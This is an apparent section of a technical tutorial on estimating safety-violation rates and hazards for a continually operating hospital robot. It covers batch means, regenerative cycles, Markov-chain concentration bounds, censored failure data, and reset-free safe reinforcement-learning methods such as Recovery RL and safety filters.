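This definition assumes the policy is frozen and the surroundings follow fixed probabilities. *Position* (2026) notes that deployed agents typically stop learning, but argues that they should continue. If the agent keeps learning or conditions drift, the rate can change while the hospital is measuring it.

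With a finite number of states, the average converges on every run, but different runs may converge to different values. Suppose the robot can enter the east wing through a door that its policy never opens from the inside. If it violates its constraint on 0.1% of steps in the west wing and 5% in the east wing, the long-run rate is 5% once it has gone through the door. If it could get trapped in either wing, the long-run rate would depend on which wing it got trapped in.

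The violation rate doesn't depend on the starting state if the policy leads to a single recurrent class, a set of states that the robot eventually enters, never leaves and keeps revisiting. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, state this condition for average reward, and the same condition applies to violation rates.

A policy may not take a way back even when one exists. Wan and colleagues designed their reset-free tasks so that some sequence of actions leads from almost any state to any other. For example, they let a four-legged robot move its legs further so that it could get up after flipping over. Even so, a simulated humanoid learning to stand up stayed for a long time in a small range of low positions. A frozen policy that behaved this way might stay there forever.

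### A chain with two states

In a simple example, at each step a robot has a 0.001 probability of entering violation if it is not in violation, and a 0.05 probability of leaving violation if it is. At ten steps a second, the robot goes an average of 100 seconds before a violation begins, and the violation lasts an average of two seconds.

In the long run, the robot must enter violation as often as it leaves:

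(1 − v) × 0.001 = v × 0.05, so v = 0.001/0.051 = 1.96%.

Whether the robot began in violation soon stops mattering. After 100 steps, the probability of being in violation is 2.5% if it did and 1.95% if it didn't. After 200 steps, both probabilities are 1.96%.

Consecutive steps are strongly related, however. The correlation between two steps that are k steps apart, called the autocorrelation, is λᵏ, where λ = 1 − 0.001 − 0.05 = 0.949. It is still 0.59 after a full second. This increases the variance of the observed rate, which for a long run is about

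(v(1 − v)/n) × (1 + 2λ + 2λ² + …) = (v(1 − v)/n) × (1 + λ)/(1 − λ).

The last factor makes this variance 38.2 times what it would be if the steps were independent. *Estimating accuracy of the MCMC variance estimator* (2019) defines the effective sample size as n times the ratio of the single-step variance to the long-run variance, which here is n/38.2. A run of 100,000 steps, or just under three hours, is therefore worth about 2,600 independent steps.

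The 95% margin of error is ±0.53 percentage points. Treating the steps as independent would give ±0.09, and that interval would contain the true rate only about a quarter of the time. The correct margin is wider because the run's 100,000 steps include only about 98 separate violations, and their lengths vary a lot.

If the hospital wants to know how often violations begin, it can count the beginnings instead. It would expect about 98 of them in a run of this length, with a 95% margin of about ±19.

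### Batch means

In practice, the hospital doesn't know the two probabilities, and its robot has far more than two states. The hospital can still estimate the margin from the record using batch means. Flegal, Haran and Jones (2008), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, describe this method for computer simulations that estimate an average from a long chain of related samples, which is the same statistical problem.

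1. Divide the n steps into a consecutive batches of b steps each. A convenient choice for b is the square root of n.
2. Calculate the violation rate in each batch.
3. Calculate σ̂² = b/(a − 1) × the sum of (batch rate − overall rate)² over all the batches.
4. Report the overall rate with a margin of t·σ̂/√n, where t comes from Student's t distribution with a − 1 degrees of freedom and is about 2 when there are many batches.

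If the batches are much longer than a typical violation and the correlation around it, their rates are almost independent, and the spread of those rates reflects the real uncertainty. A run of 100,000 steps gives 316 batches of 316 steps, with 144 steps left over. The table shows the typical result for the two-state chain.

| Steps per batch | Length of batch | Typical 95% margin (percentage points) |
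|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | ±0.09 |
| 10 | 1 second | ±0.25 |
| 100 | 10 seconds | ±0.48 |
| 316 | 32 seconds | ±0.52 |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | ±0.53 |

If the margin keeps growing as the batches get longer, the batches are probably still too short. But if they are very long, there are too few of them to measure the spread well. Flegal and colleagues warn that the estimate doesn't generally converge to the right value if the number of batches stays fixed, so both the number of batches and their length should grow with the run. *Batch means and spectral variance estimators in Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2008) derives the best batch length up to an unknown constant. *Batch size selection for variance estimators in MCMC* (Liu, Vats and Flegal, 2018) proposes a way to estimate the best length from the data.

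A bad start can also spoil a short run. In a toy problem with a true answer of 2, Flegal and colleagues got 2.003 after 1,000 steps from a sensible start, with a standard error of 0.055. From a start far outside the usual range, they got 13.06 with a standard error of 11.01, which was large enough to be a clear warning. If a run will stop once the margin of error is small enough, they also advise setting a minimum length first, because an early margin can be too small by chance.

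Sometimes the batch rates give no warning that the estimate is too low. A 1,000-step run of the two-state chain that begins outside violation has a 37% chance of containing no violations, in which case every batch rate and the margin are zero. If the robot behaves badly only during a weekly fire drill, the batches from the six days between drills will all have similar rates that are too low.

Comparing several robots that started in different places can reveal some of these problems. If their rates differ by much more than their margins of error, at least one run has probably missed something important. The Gelman–Rubin diagnostic, which Flegal and colleagues compare with batch means, uses this idea. But the rates can be similar because every run missed the same thing.

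### Splitting the run at returns to a fixed state

Regenerative simulation, which Flegal and colleagues mention as an alternative to batch means, divides the record into independent cycles. A new cycle starts each time the robot returns to one particular state, such as standing in its dock beside an empty corridor. The cycles are independent because the future of a Markov chain depends only on its present state.

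1. Choose a state that the robot visits often, without looking at the violations.
2. Start a new cycle at each return to that state, and discard the incomplete cycles at the beginning and end.
3. For each cycle i, record the number of violating steps Y_i and the total number of steps L_i.
4. Estimate the rate as v̂ = ΣY_i/ΣL_i.
5. Estimate the standard error as √(Σ(Y_i − v̂·L_i)²)/ΣL_i.

The estimate is a ratio of totals, because averaging the cycles' separate rates would give short cycles too much weight. In the two-state example, a cycle can begin whenever a violation ends, so a run of 100,000 steps contains about 98 cycles. The margin is again ±0.53 percentage points.

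The result is unreliable if there are only a few cycles or if one cycle contains most of the violations. The last, incomplete cycle also needs a separate check. If the robot spent the final five hours wedged in a doorway, discarding that cycle would remove the worst violation in the record.

A physical robot never returns to exactly the same state. It may be back in its dock while a crowd gathers around the corner, and that crowd may affect several deliveries in a row. If cycles with many violations tend to follow one another, the chosen state leaves out something that affects violations. The hospital can then group neighbouring cycles into longer batches.

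### Bounds that need a mixing time

Batch means and splitting give margins of error that become accurate as the run gets longer. A concentration bound is valid for a run of any length, but it requires knowing how quickly the effect of the chain's starting state fades. One measure of this is the mixing time, the number of steps until the distribution of states is within a fixed distance of the long-run distribution, whatever the starting state. For the two-state chain and a distance of 0.25, the mixing time is 27 steps.

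The bound itself uses λ, which is 0 if the steps are independent and close to 1 if the chain forgets slowly. Kachaiev (2026), in *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains*, gives a new proof of a result from *Hoeffding's lemma for Markov Chains and its applications to statistical learning* (2018). When each step counts as 0 or 1, the probability that the observed rate is at least h below the true rate is at most

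exp(−2nh² × (1 − λ)/(1 + λ)).

The last factor is the one that reduced 100,000 steps to about 2,600. No larger factor would work for every chain.

To get a 95% upper confidence bound, we set this probability to 5% and solve for h. With λ = 0.949 and n = 100,000, h is 2.4 percentage points, so an observed rate of 1.96% gives an upper bound of about 4.4%. The margin is this wide because the formula holds for every possible violation rate, including 50%, where the observed rate varies most.

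Bernstein's inequality can give a tighter bound for rare violations because it accounts for their smaller variance. *Bernstein's inequalities for general Markov chains* (2018) proves a version for general state spaces and argues that the method behind some earlier versions doesn't work in that setting.

The hospital doesn't need the exact value of λ. Kachaiev notes that any upper bound below 1 is valid, but a looser one widens the margin. If the hospital knows only that λ is at most 0.99, the margin grows from 2.4 to 5.5 percentage points. If it uses a value below the true λ, the margin may be invalid.

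The formula also assumes that the run begins in a state drawn from the long-run distribution. If it doesn't, we can multiply the error probability by the largest ratio of any state's starting probability to its long-run probability. The two-state chain is in violation on one step in 51, so if it always starts in violation, the ratio is 51. The margin then rises from 2.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

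### Estimating the mixing time from the same run

If the hospital doesn't know λ, it can try to estimate it from the record. For a chain with few states, it can count the transitions from each state, turn the counts into probabilities and calculate λ from them. The bound must then also account for the error in this estimate.

*Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) gave the first procedure for calculating a confidence interval for the mixing time from one run alone, without resets or prior knowledge of the chain's probabilities. The chain must have finitely many states and be reversible, which here means that a long record has the same statistics when read backwards. Every two-state chain with a long-run rate, like this one, is reversible, but the chain for a robot that normally drives forwards isn't, even if the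 robot can undo everything it does. *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods* (2012) gives bounds for non-reversible chains, using a different measure of how quickly they stop depending on their starting state.

The required run can be very long. A later version, *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017), puts the length at roughly

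1/(π⋆ × γ⋆ × ε²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here π⋆ is the long-run share of time in the rarest state, γ⋆ is 1 − λ, and ε is the permitted relative error in the estimate of γ⋆. For a 10% error in the two-state example, the formula gives 1/(0.0196 × 0.051 × 0.01), or 100,000 steps. That is the whole three-hour run.

With more states, the run needed can be impractically long. The same work shows that for some chains with d states, any method needs about log(d)/γ⋆ visits to each state on average. With the same γ⋆ and a million states, far fewer than a robot that steers by camera can have, that is about 270 visits each, or ten months of continuous operation.

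Estimating the mixing time from the same run is also circular. If the robot has spent the whole run in the west wing, the record can't show how rarely it moves between wings. The estimated mixing time then describes only the west wing and may be misleadingly short. *Empirical and Instance-Dependent Estimation of Markov Chain and Mixing Time* (2019) estimates the mixing time with different mathematics, but no method can provide information about a part of the hospital that the robot never visited. For most deployed robots, batch means over a long run, checked against other robots, are probably more useful than a bound based on an estimated mixing time.

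### Failures that end the record

All these methods assume that the robot can recover from a violation. If it falls down a staircase and stays there, and every later step counts as a violation, its long-run rate is 100%. That rate is the same whether the robot falls after a day or after ten years, so it can't be used to compare robots. The hospital needs to know how often such failures begin.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, call this kind of failure absorption. If ε_t is the probability that a working robot fails irreversibly at step t, the probability that it is still working after n steps is

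(1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂) × … × (1 − ε_n).

This product approaches zero if the risk always stays above some fixed positive level. For example, if the risk is one in 100,000 at every step, a robot has only a 1% chance of failing in a 1,000-step test episode. Its chance of failing in an eight-hour shift of 288,000 steps is 94%, so a short test can make the robot look safe when it isn't.

The researchers studied absorption in simulated tasks where they could vary how hard it was to recover from a mistake. In one task, a robot arm moved an object on a table. For agents trained without resets, the share of test runs that ended in an unrecoverable state rose from 10% to 95% as the researchers moved the targets closer to the edge. They then added a shelf within the arm's reach to catch the object. The object fell off the table just as often, but no run ended in an unrecoverable state. Falls per hour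 and permanent failures per hour are therefore different rates, and the hospital should record both.

It can be hard to tell whether a failure is permanent. The researchers saved the simulator's state, tried various ways to recover, and labelled the state irreversible if all of them failed. They call the result a lower bound on irreversibility, but the labels could also overstate it, because the search may have missed a way to recover. A hospital can't save and restore the world like this, so it might instead count a failure as permanent if a technician has to rescue the robot.

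An unbroken run can contain at most one permanent failure, so one robot provides very little information. Suppose a robot fails after 300 hours and its hazard (the failure rate per hour for a robot that is still working) is constant. The 90% confidence interval for the hazard runs from one failure per 5,850 hours to one per 100 hours.

The hospital should therefore pool the hours of several robots. Suppose it runs 20 robots for up to 500 hours each. Three fail, after 100, 250 and 400 hours, and 17 are still working at the end. The records of the 17 are censored, meaning that they end before a failure has happened. Their hours still count:

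3/(100 + 250 + 400 + 17 × 500) = 3/9,250, or about one failure per 3,080 hours.

Leaving out the robots that survived would give 3 failures in 750 hours, or one per 250 hours, a rate 12 times too high. Censoring can also bias the estimate downward. If staff switch off robots that seem about to fail, the most dangerous runs end without a recorded failure, and the estimated hazard will be too low for robots that nobody is watching.

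If there are no failures in a total of T hours and the hazard is constant, the 95% upper confidence bound on the hazard is about 3/T, just as the bound on the failure rate per episode is about 3/n after n clean test episodes. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the bound is about one failure per 3,333 hours. A robot with that hazard would have a 93% chance of failing within a year of continuous operation.

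The 10,000 hours could come from 1,000 robots that each ran for ten hours or from ten robots that each ran for 1,000. The formula gives the same bound for both, but the bound is valid only if the hazard is constant. If the wheels start to slip after 800 hours, the first test can't detect it. If most failures happen in the first hour in a new building, the second test includes only ten such hours. When there are enough failures, the hospital can check whether the hazard is constant by comparing the rates for new and old robots. When there are none, it should at least run the test for as long as the robots will operate in use. The calculation also assumes that the robots fail independently, so it overstates the evidence from 20 robots that could all fail in the same power cut.

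### Intended start states or the continuing run

A robot can perform well whenever somebody puts it in a sensible place but get into trouble if left alone. Sharma, Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways of evaluating agents that learn with few or no resets in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

Deployed evaluation takes the policy that the agent has learned so far and runs it in separate episodes from the intended start states. Continuing evaluation measures the average reward per step that the agent collects over its whole life:

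lim (1/h) × E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_h], as h → ∞.

This includes exploratory actions and the behaviour of every policy the agent uses during the run. If we replace the reward with c_t, deployed evaluation gives a violation rate per test episode or per test step, and continuing evaluation gives the rate over the whole run. For a frozen policy with a single recurrent class, the rate over the whole run is the long-run rate v.

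The table compares four methods on two simulated tasks, with scores averaged over five training runs. In one task, a robot arm had to close a door. In the other, a gripper had to move a mug to a target on a table. The agent received a reward only when it reached its goal. The ordinary method tried to maximise reward. FBRL alternated between doing the task and undoing it, R3L alternated between doing the task and seeking unfamiliar states, and VaPRL practised on a series of increasingly difficult goals. The deployed score ranges from 0 to 1, and the continuing score is the average reward per step.

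| Method | Door, deployed | Door, continuing | Mug, deployed | Mug, continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.373 | 0.32 | 0.012 |
| FBRL | 1.00 | 0.329 | 0.94 | 0.005 |
| R3L | 0.54 | 0.369 | 0.96 | 0.001 |
| VaPRL | 0.94 | 0.574 | 0.98 | 0.009 |

In the door task, the ordinary method's final policy never succeeded from the intended start states and FBRL's always did, yet the two methods collected about the same reward during training. Sharma and colleagues explain that an ordinary agent has an incentive to stay at the goal and keep collecting reward, while the other agents leave it to practise. In the mug task, R3L's final policy scored three times as high as the ordinary method's, but R3L collected only about a tenth as much reward during training.

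The researchers reset the environment every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, so these runs were not completely unbroken. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that the results therefore don't show how the agents would learn without the help of resets.

The experiments measured reward, but violation rates can diverge in the same way, even for one frozen policy. Suppose a robot enters violation with probability 0.001 per step and leaves it with the same probability. Its long-run violation rate is 50%. In 1,000-step test episodes that always start outside violation, the rate is only 28%, because each reset ends any violation in progress. The 28% rate applies to a hospital that resets the robot every 1,000 steps, and the 50% rate to one that leaves it running.

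The result of a deployed evaluation also depends on the starting states. Sharma and colleagues tested policies for the mug task from starting states spread evenly over the whole range. The performance of a policy trained with frequent resets fell by 37.4%, compared with 14.3% for FBRL and 2% for VaPRL. Most of this difference would not have shown up in a test from the usual starting states.

The choice between episodes and a continuing run also affects what an agent learns. Wan and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk, with a reset and a penalty of 10 whenever it was about to fall. One version maximised reward only up to the next reset, and the other also counted the reward after it. They then ran the policies for 10,000 steps, continuing after any reset. With the TD3 algorithm, the first version averaged 0.4 resets and the second 111.6. The second also earned more reward per step,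 7.92 compared with 5.67, so falling was worth the penalty.

A larger penalty usually reduced the number of resets. For the humanoid trained on the continuing task, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut the average number of resets from 274.6 to 5.5. Its reward per step, excluding penalties, rose from 6.21 to 7.78. Agents trained for continuing operation therefore don't have to fall often, but they may if the designer sets a small penalty for resets.

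## Guarantees for learning without resets or a simulator

A robot that keeps learning while it works in the hospital needs a bound that holds there during learning. Most training bounds assume that somebody resets the agent to a start state after every episode, and researchers usually meet this condition with a simulator. Without resets or a simulator, several conditions that the proofs rely on no longer hold.

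Violations in a simulator harm no one. The step-wise bound of Xiong and colleagues allowed about 50,000 unsafe steps even on a tiny problem, and in a hospital each of those steps could injure someone. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) also points out that a modern simulator can reduce hours of real experience to minutes.

Resets start every episode from the same distribution of states, so a mistake in one episode can't affect the next, and the learner can compare policies directly. Without resets, each policy starts wherever the previous one left the robot, which may be stuck.

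A simulator also lets the agent try an action on a copy of the world before taking it for real, and collect data about any situation without having to reach it first. Researchers have found partial substitutes for all of this, but each requires its own assumption.

### A second policy that goes back

Leave No Trace (Eysenbach et al., 2017) trains two policies together, one to do the task and one to return the agent to its start states. In the hospital, the first policy would drive the robot to a ward and the second would drive it back to its dock, so the next attempt could begin without anybody carrying the robot back.

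The reset policy also cuts risky attempts short. Its critic estimates how well the robot could get back after the next action, and the reset policy takes over if the estimate is too low. Suppose the critic predicts a 95% chance of getting back from the top of a ramp and a 60% chance from the bottom. With a threshold of 90%, the robot turns round at the top.

This protects against getting stuck or falling down a staircase, but not against every violation. A robot that bumps into a patient can still drive home, so the critic won't prevent the collision. The critic also has to learn where return is impossible. If it learns this only from experience, somebody will have to rescue the robot a few times first.

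Nguyen and Cheng (2023), in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, note that Leave No Trace requires knowing in advance which states need a rescue. They also found no earlier work on reset-free learning with a proven guarantee. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, note that returning all the way to the starting state can be impractical or inefficient. For example, a robot that gets too close to the stairs can back away a metre instead of driving all the way to its dock.

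### Resets as a cost

Nguyen and Cheng obtain a guarantee by treating each reset as a violation. Their agent works in episodes of H steps, but each episode starts where the last one ended. A person moves the agent only if it enters a reset state, meaning any state that would normally need human help. The agent doesn't know beforehand which states these are. Entering a reset state has a cost of 1 and ends the reward for that episode, and the limit on the expected cost is zero.

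The algorithm uses a Lagrange multiplier, as in ordinary constrained training, but the multiplier depends on the episode's start state s:

expected reward from s − λ(s) × probability of a reset from s.

Different start states normally make this difficult, because the best policy for one start can be wrong for another. If the robot may take a 1% risk per episode, whether it should squeeze past a trolley depends on how much of that 1% it has already used. With a limit of zero, the robot has no risk allowance to use up, so whether an action is compatible with avoiding every reset doesn't depend on where the robot came from. Nguyen and Cheng prove that, as a result, one policy is best for all the start states from which the agent can avoid a reset.

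They then treat learning as a game between one player that chooses the policy and another that chooses λ. Each player's regret is the amount by which its choices did worse than a particular fixed choice would have done. The expected number of resets is at most the sum of the two regrets, so resets become rarer if both regrets grow more slowly than the number of episodes. For a problem with S states, A actions and K episodes, their algorithm's bound on the number of resets is of the order of

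√(S³·A³·H⁴·K).

Safe episodes can't cancel unsafe ones in this total, because the limit is zero and the probability of a reset can't be negative. But with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode, the bound allows a reset in every episode until the number of episodes, K, passes 625 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. At ten steps a second, that is about ten years of continuous operation. The result is a theorem, so there is no number of trials to assess.

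The main assumption is that every episode begins in a state from which some policy has no chance of needing a reset. If the robot ends an episode rolling towards a staircase too fast to stop, the next episode would break this assumption. Nguyen and Cheng reply that a person should reset the robot in such a state. The reset states must therefore include the whole backward reachable tube, and somebody must recognise the danger and step in before the fall. The theorem counts these interventions, so it depends on the supervisor always making them in time.

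Nguyen and Cheng acknowledge that their setting is still episodic and suggest a version without episodes as future work. The episodes matter because an agent that resets receives no more reward until the episode ends. In a continuing task, an agent may gain reward by resetting, as Wan and colleagues' simulated humanoid did when falling was worth the penalty.

### A limit on the long-run average

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, remove the episodes. Their agent learns from one run of T steps and tries to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost under a limit. If c is 1 for a violating step and 0 otherwise, and the limit is 2.5%, the total excess is

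(c₁ − 0.025) + (c₂ − 0.025) + … + (c_T − 0.025).

They prove that, with high probability, both this total and the lost reward grow no faster than about √T. Unlike most episodic bounds, this one applies to the costs the agent actually incurred rather than to expected costs. If the total excess after a million steps is at most 1,000, the run contains at most 26,000 violating steps, or 2.6%. Safe periods still offset unsafe ones, so all 26,000 could occur in the same afternoon.

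The algorithm gives the agent a running total z of its excess so far. Each violating step adds 0.975 to z and each safe step subtracts 0.025. The agent then learns from an adjusted reward,

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the total after the step. The function Φ is zero when z is below zero, rises as a curve until z reaches √T, and then rises in a straight line:

Φ(z) = Λz²/(2√T) for z between 0 and √T,

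Φ(z) = Λ(z − √T/2) for larger z.

Λ is 2 divided by the slack, which is how far below the limit some policy can keep its violation rate. Suppose the run lasts a million steps and some policy has a violation rate of 1.5%, one percentage point below the limit. The slack is then 0.01 and Λ is 200. A violation carries no penalty while z is well below zero. The penalty is about 98 points of reward at z = 500 and 195 points when z is above 1,000. A step can earn at most one point.

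A Lagrange multiplier has a similar effect, but the agent's estimates of future reward go out of date whenever the multiplier changes. Here the penalty for a violation is a fixed function of z, which the agent can observe, and the agent can calculate exactly how each action will change z.

The theorem assumes that the environment is weakly communicating, which means that its states fall into two groups. Within the main group, some policy can get the agent from any state to any other. The remaining states are temporary, such as a loading bay that the robot crosses only on its first day, and the agent eventually leaves them for good whatever it does. This assumption is about the building and doesn't guarantee that every policy has a single recurrent class, so a particular policy may still trap the robot in one wing.

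The bound on the total excess is roughly

S²·A·√T × (b_r + b_c + b_c²),

plus a smaller number of terms of the same order in T. Here b_c is the most that the starting state can change the total future cost under the best policy, compared with its long-run average, and b_r is the same quantity for reward. With 20 states, 5 actions and a bracket equal to 1, the bound says nothing until the run passes 4 million steps, or about five days. But suppose that the best policy's violations follow the two-state chain from the discussion of unbroken runs. A start in violation then adds 19.6 violating steps on average, so b_c is 19.6 and the bracket is at least 404. The bound would say nothing for about 2,000 years.

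The agent must also know the slack, values for b_r and b_c, and the reward and cost of every action in every state. Only the next-state probabilities are unknown. A learned cost function would therefore have to be correct before the run began.

Yu and colleagues call the algorithm computationally efficient, meaning that its running time doesn't grow exponentially. It still needs about S²·A·T^2.5 operations, or 2 × 10¹⁸ for the same small problem and a million steps. A computer doing a trillion operations a second would need about 23 days for that, while the robot would take the million steps in 28 hours.

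The algorithm was tested only in simulation, on a small artificial problem, with ten runs of 32,000 steps. The total excess and the lost reward both grew more slowly than run length. For two older algorithms, the total excess grew in proportion to run length, so their violation rates stayed above the limit.

### One good policy from one continuing run

A bound on the whole run doesn't show the hospital which policy to keep. *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* (Wang, 2026) studies an agent that explores in one run without resets, decides when it has enough data, and then recommends one fixed policy. With a chosen probability, that policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible from every starting state.

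The number of steps required is of the order of

startup + S·A·(B + 1)/ε² + S·A·D/ε.

D is the diameter, the average time the quickest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. B measures how much the starting state matters under the best policy and is never larger than D. The startup term counts the steps spent learning how to move between states. With 20 states, 5 actions, a diameter of 100 steps and ε = 0.01, the total is at most about 100 million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. A robot that takes ten steps a second would need about 116 days to take that many.

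Wang proves that for a broad class of problems, when high accuracy is required, a learner without a simulator needs the same order of steps in the worst case as a learner with a simulator that can start from any state, even though the second learner never has to travel to the state it wants to sample.

The agent avoids long stretches of travel between states by collecting data in proportions that the environment can supply. Suppose it can reach a rare state from a common one with a probability of 0.01 per step. Collecting equal amounts of data from both takes about 50 steps per useful observation, while accepting observations roughly as often as the states occur takes about one. In Wang's example, both choices score equally well on the measure of coverage that the proof uses. A simulator is still faster in practice, and mistakes in it are harmless. At 1,000 times real speed, the 116 days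 would take less than three hours.

Wang's problem has no cost constraint, but the reward can represent one. Suppose each step earns 0 if it violates the constraint and 1 otherwise. The recommended policy then has a long-run violation rate within ε of the lowest possible. The algorithm also calculates a lower bound L on the policy's average reward, so 1 − L is an upper confidence bound on its violation rate. This applies to the single policy the hospital would deploy.

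But this version ignores deliveries, so the recommended policy might stand still. The agent may also violate its constraint any number of times while exploring. The proof requires a known reward for every action, a finite list of states, and a finite diameter, which means the agent can get from any state to any other. Wang's numerical illustration covers only the statistical calculation, with data divided evenly between actions, and doesn't test the full exploration method.

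### A one-way door

A single irreversible mistake breaks both assumptions. If the robot can fall down a staircase and can't climb back up, the diameter is infinite. The hospital isn't weakly communicating either, because the robot could stay on either floor forever and no policy leads back up.

A different proof would not solve this problem. Suppose the robot finds two identical doors, one leading to the pharmacy, where it could earn much more reward, and the other to the staircase. If it never opens either door, it loses reward at every step. If it opens one, it has a 50% chance of falling. If every step after a fall counts as a violation, a fall at step 1,000 of a million-step run produces 999,000 violating steps, while the 2.5% limit allows 25,000. Without more information, no algorithm can rule out both outcomes, so no bound of order √T can cover both lost reward and violations.

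Nguyen and Cheng use a similar construction to defend their own assumption. If the agent could avoid resets only from the first state, an unlucky action could cause a reset to a state with no safe action. Every later episode would then need a reset too.

The theorem can also be useless even when the weakly communicating assumption holds. Suppose every policy has some small chance of falling at each step. Every state upstairs is then temporary, and the bottom of the stairs is the main group. If the robot switches off when it lands, it commits no further violations and every policy has the same long-run reward of zero. The guarantee then holds for a robot that no longer works, because its average cost meets the limit and its long-run reward equals that of the best policy.

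To avoid an irreversible mistake it has never made, an agent needs information from outside its own experience. This information can come from recorded violations, a policy already known to be safe, or a model of the environment.

### Recorded violations and a recovery policy

Recovery RL, a method by Thananjeyan and colleagues, starts with a set of recorded violations. People can collect these under supervision, for instance by steering the robot slowly into padded obstacles. The recordings don't have to show the robot doing the task. The algorithm uses them to train a safety critic and a recovery policy before the agent starts to learn.

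The task policy then proposes an action at each step. If the critic's estimate of future risk is at or below a threshold, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the recovery policy acts and tries to lower the risk. The recovery policy only has to reach a nearby safe state, whereas the reset policy in Leave No Trace has to return to the start.

When the recovery policy steps in, the algorithm records the result as if the agent had taken the action that the task policy proposed. If the task policy proposes driving towards the stairs and the recovery policy backs away, the task policy learns that this proposal doesn't advance the task. In the one simulated task where the researchers tested the agent without this change to the records, it rarely succeeded.

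The researchers ran six simulated tasks, with ten runs per method. They scored each method by dividing successes by violations, after adding one to each. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. In a task where a gripper had to lift a block without toppling others, the agent had 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 were violations. It still did well with 1,000 but much worse with fewer.

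They also trained a physical surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, to bring its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. They supplied 6,000 recorded steps, including 649 violations, and ran each method three times. Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. It also did better in a second physical task, where the arm had to stay out of an invisible zone.

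These results come from training, not from a finished policy. Three runs can show a large difference between methods, but they are too few to estimate well how much the results vary. In the obstacle task, a neural network detected the arm's collisions, so the collision count also depends on its accuracy.

The researchers recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when each violation happened. If it was, the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to avoid it. If it wasn't, the critic had missed the danger. The table gives the results for the version that learns its recovery policy without a model of the robot's motion.

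| Task | Setting | Violations with the recovery policy in control |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | Simulation | 95% |
| Maze | Simulation | 83% |
| Maze, using images | Simulation | 72% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | Simulation | 55% |
| Avoiding obstacles, using images | Physical robot | 0% |

On the physical robot, the critic missed the danger every time. The researchers suggest calling a human supervisor when the critic raises an alarm. This could help in most of the simulated tasks, but it would have prevented none of the robot's violations.

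The threshold of 0.05 in the physical task doesn't limit the probability of a violation to 5%, because the critic discounted the future by a factor of 0.55 per step. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps counts as 0.55⁵, or 0.0503, which just triggers the recovery policy, but one that is certain to happen in six steps counts as 0.028 and doesn't trigger it.

Recovery RL has no formal guarantee, and Thananjeyan and colleagues leave one to future work. In their experiments, a violation ends the episode and resets the environment, so the method reduces the need for resets but does not eliminate it.

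### A safe policy to fall back on

The hospital may already have a policy that is slow but safe, such as driving at walking pace and stopping whenever anyone is near. This policy can serve as a prior, meaning knowledge the agent has before it learns anything. The agent explores only while it could still switch to the safe policy and stay within its limit.

Suppose the limit is 25 expected unsafe steps per delivery. The robot has taken 12 unsafe steps so far, and a pessimistic model predicts that the safe policy would add at most 9 after the next action. The total is 21, so the robot may explore. If the prediction were 15, the total would be 27, and the robot would switch to the safe policy. The expected number of unsafe steps stays within the limit as long as the pessimistic predictions are never too low and the safe policy can take over in time.

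Liu and colleagues used a safe starting policy to keep every training episode within its limit, but their episodes began from the usual start state. Without resets, the policy must be safe from every state the agent reaches while exploring. For example, a policy that is safe in the corridors may have no good action halfway down a steep ramp.

The hospital also needs evidence that the starting policy is safe. A release test can provide this, but only for the situations that the policy itself tends to encounter. Nguyen and Cheng describe the experimental results of such methods as promising, but list a given safe policy among the extra assumptions that their own approach avoids.

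### Filters that check each action

A safety filter checks each action an agent proposes and replaces any that could make a failure unavoidable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter using the largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. If an action is certain to lead to a state in this set, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the filter substitutes an action that is.

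Their theorem says that an agent that starts inside the set and always uses a perfect filter never fails, even while learning. It also says that if an ordinary learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in the filtered environment, that policy together with the filter is nearly as good as the best policy that never fails. The theorem assumes that the environment's probabilities don't change and that a perfect filter exists. The hospital must also keep the filter on after training.

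Two approximate filters were tested on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or crossing a wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle without crossing a wall. Each method was trained five times per task, with each run lasting 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

The first filter used a learned critic to judge whether a situation was safe. The second checked each action by a rollout, which is a simulation of what would happen next:

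1. Simulate the proposed action.
2. Simulate a fallback policy from the resulting state for a fixed number of steps.
3. Allow the proposed action if the simulated car comes safely to a stop. Otherwise, use the fallback policy.

This works because the car always has a plan for stopping that it has already checked. If the new action passes the check, the car has a new plan, and otherwise it follows the old one. A learned critic can't guarantee this, because it may be wrong about an unfamiliar state.

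The rollout filter had no violations in either task. The learned filter had some, but fewer than either constrained policy optimization or an ordinary algorithm that ended each episode at the first violation. Both filtered agents earned at least as much reward as these two, and in the circle task the rollout filter sped up learning, probably because the car spent less time on unsafe attempts.

Five clean runs alone would be weak evidence, since the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that a run contains a violation is 45%. The argument about stopping plans is much stronger evidence, but only if the simulation is accurate and a stopped car is safe. Both conditions were easy to meet here, because the car itself was simulated and nothing could run into it. In a hospital, the filter would also have to predict what people will do.

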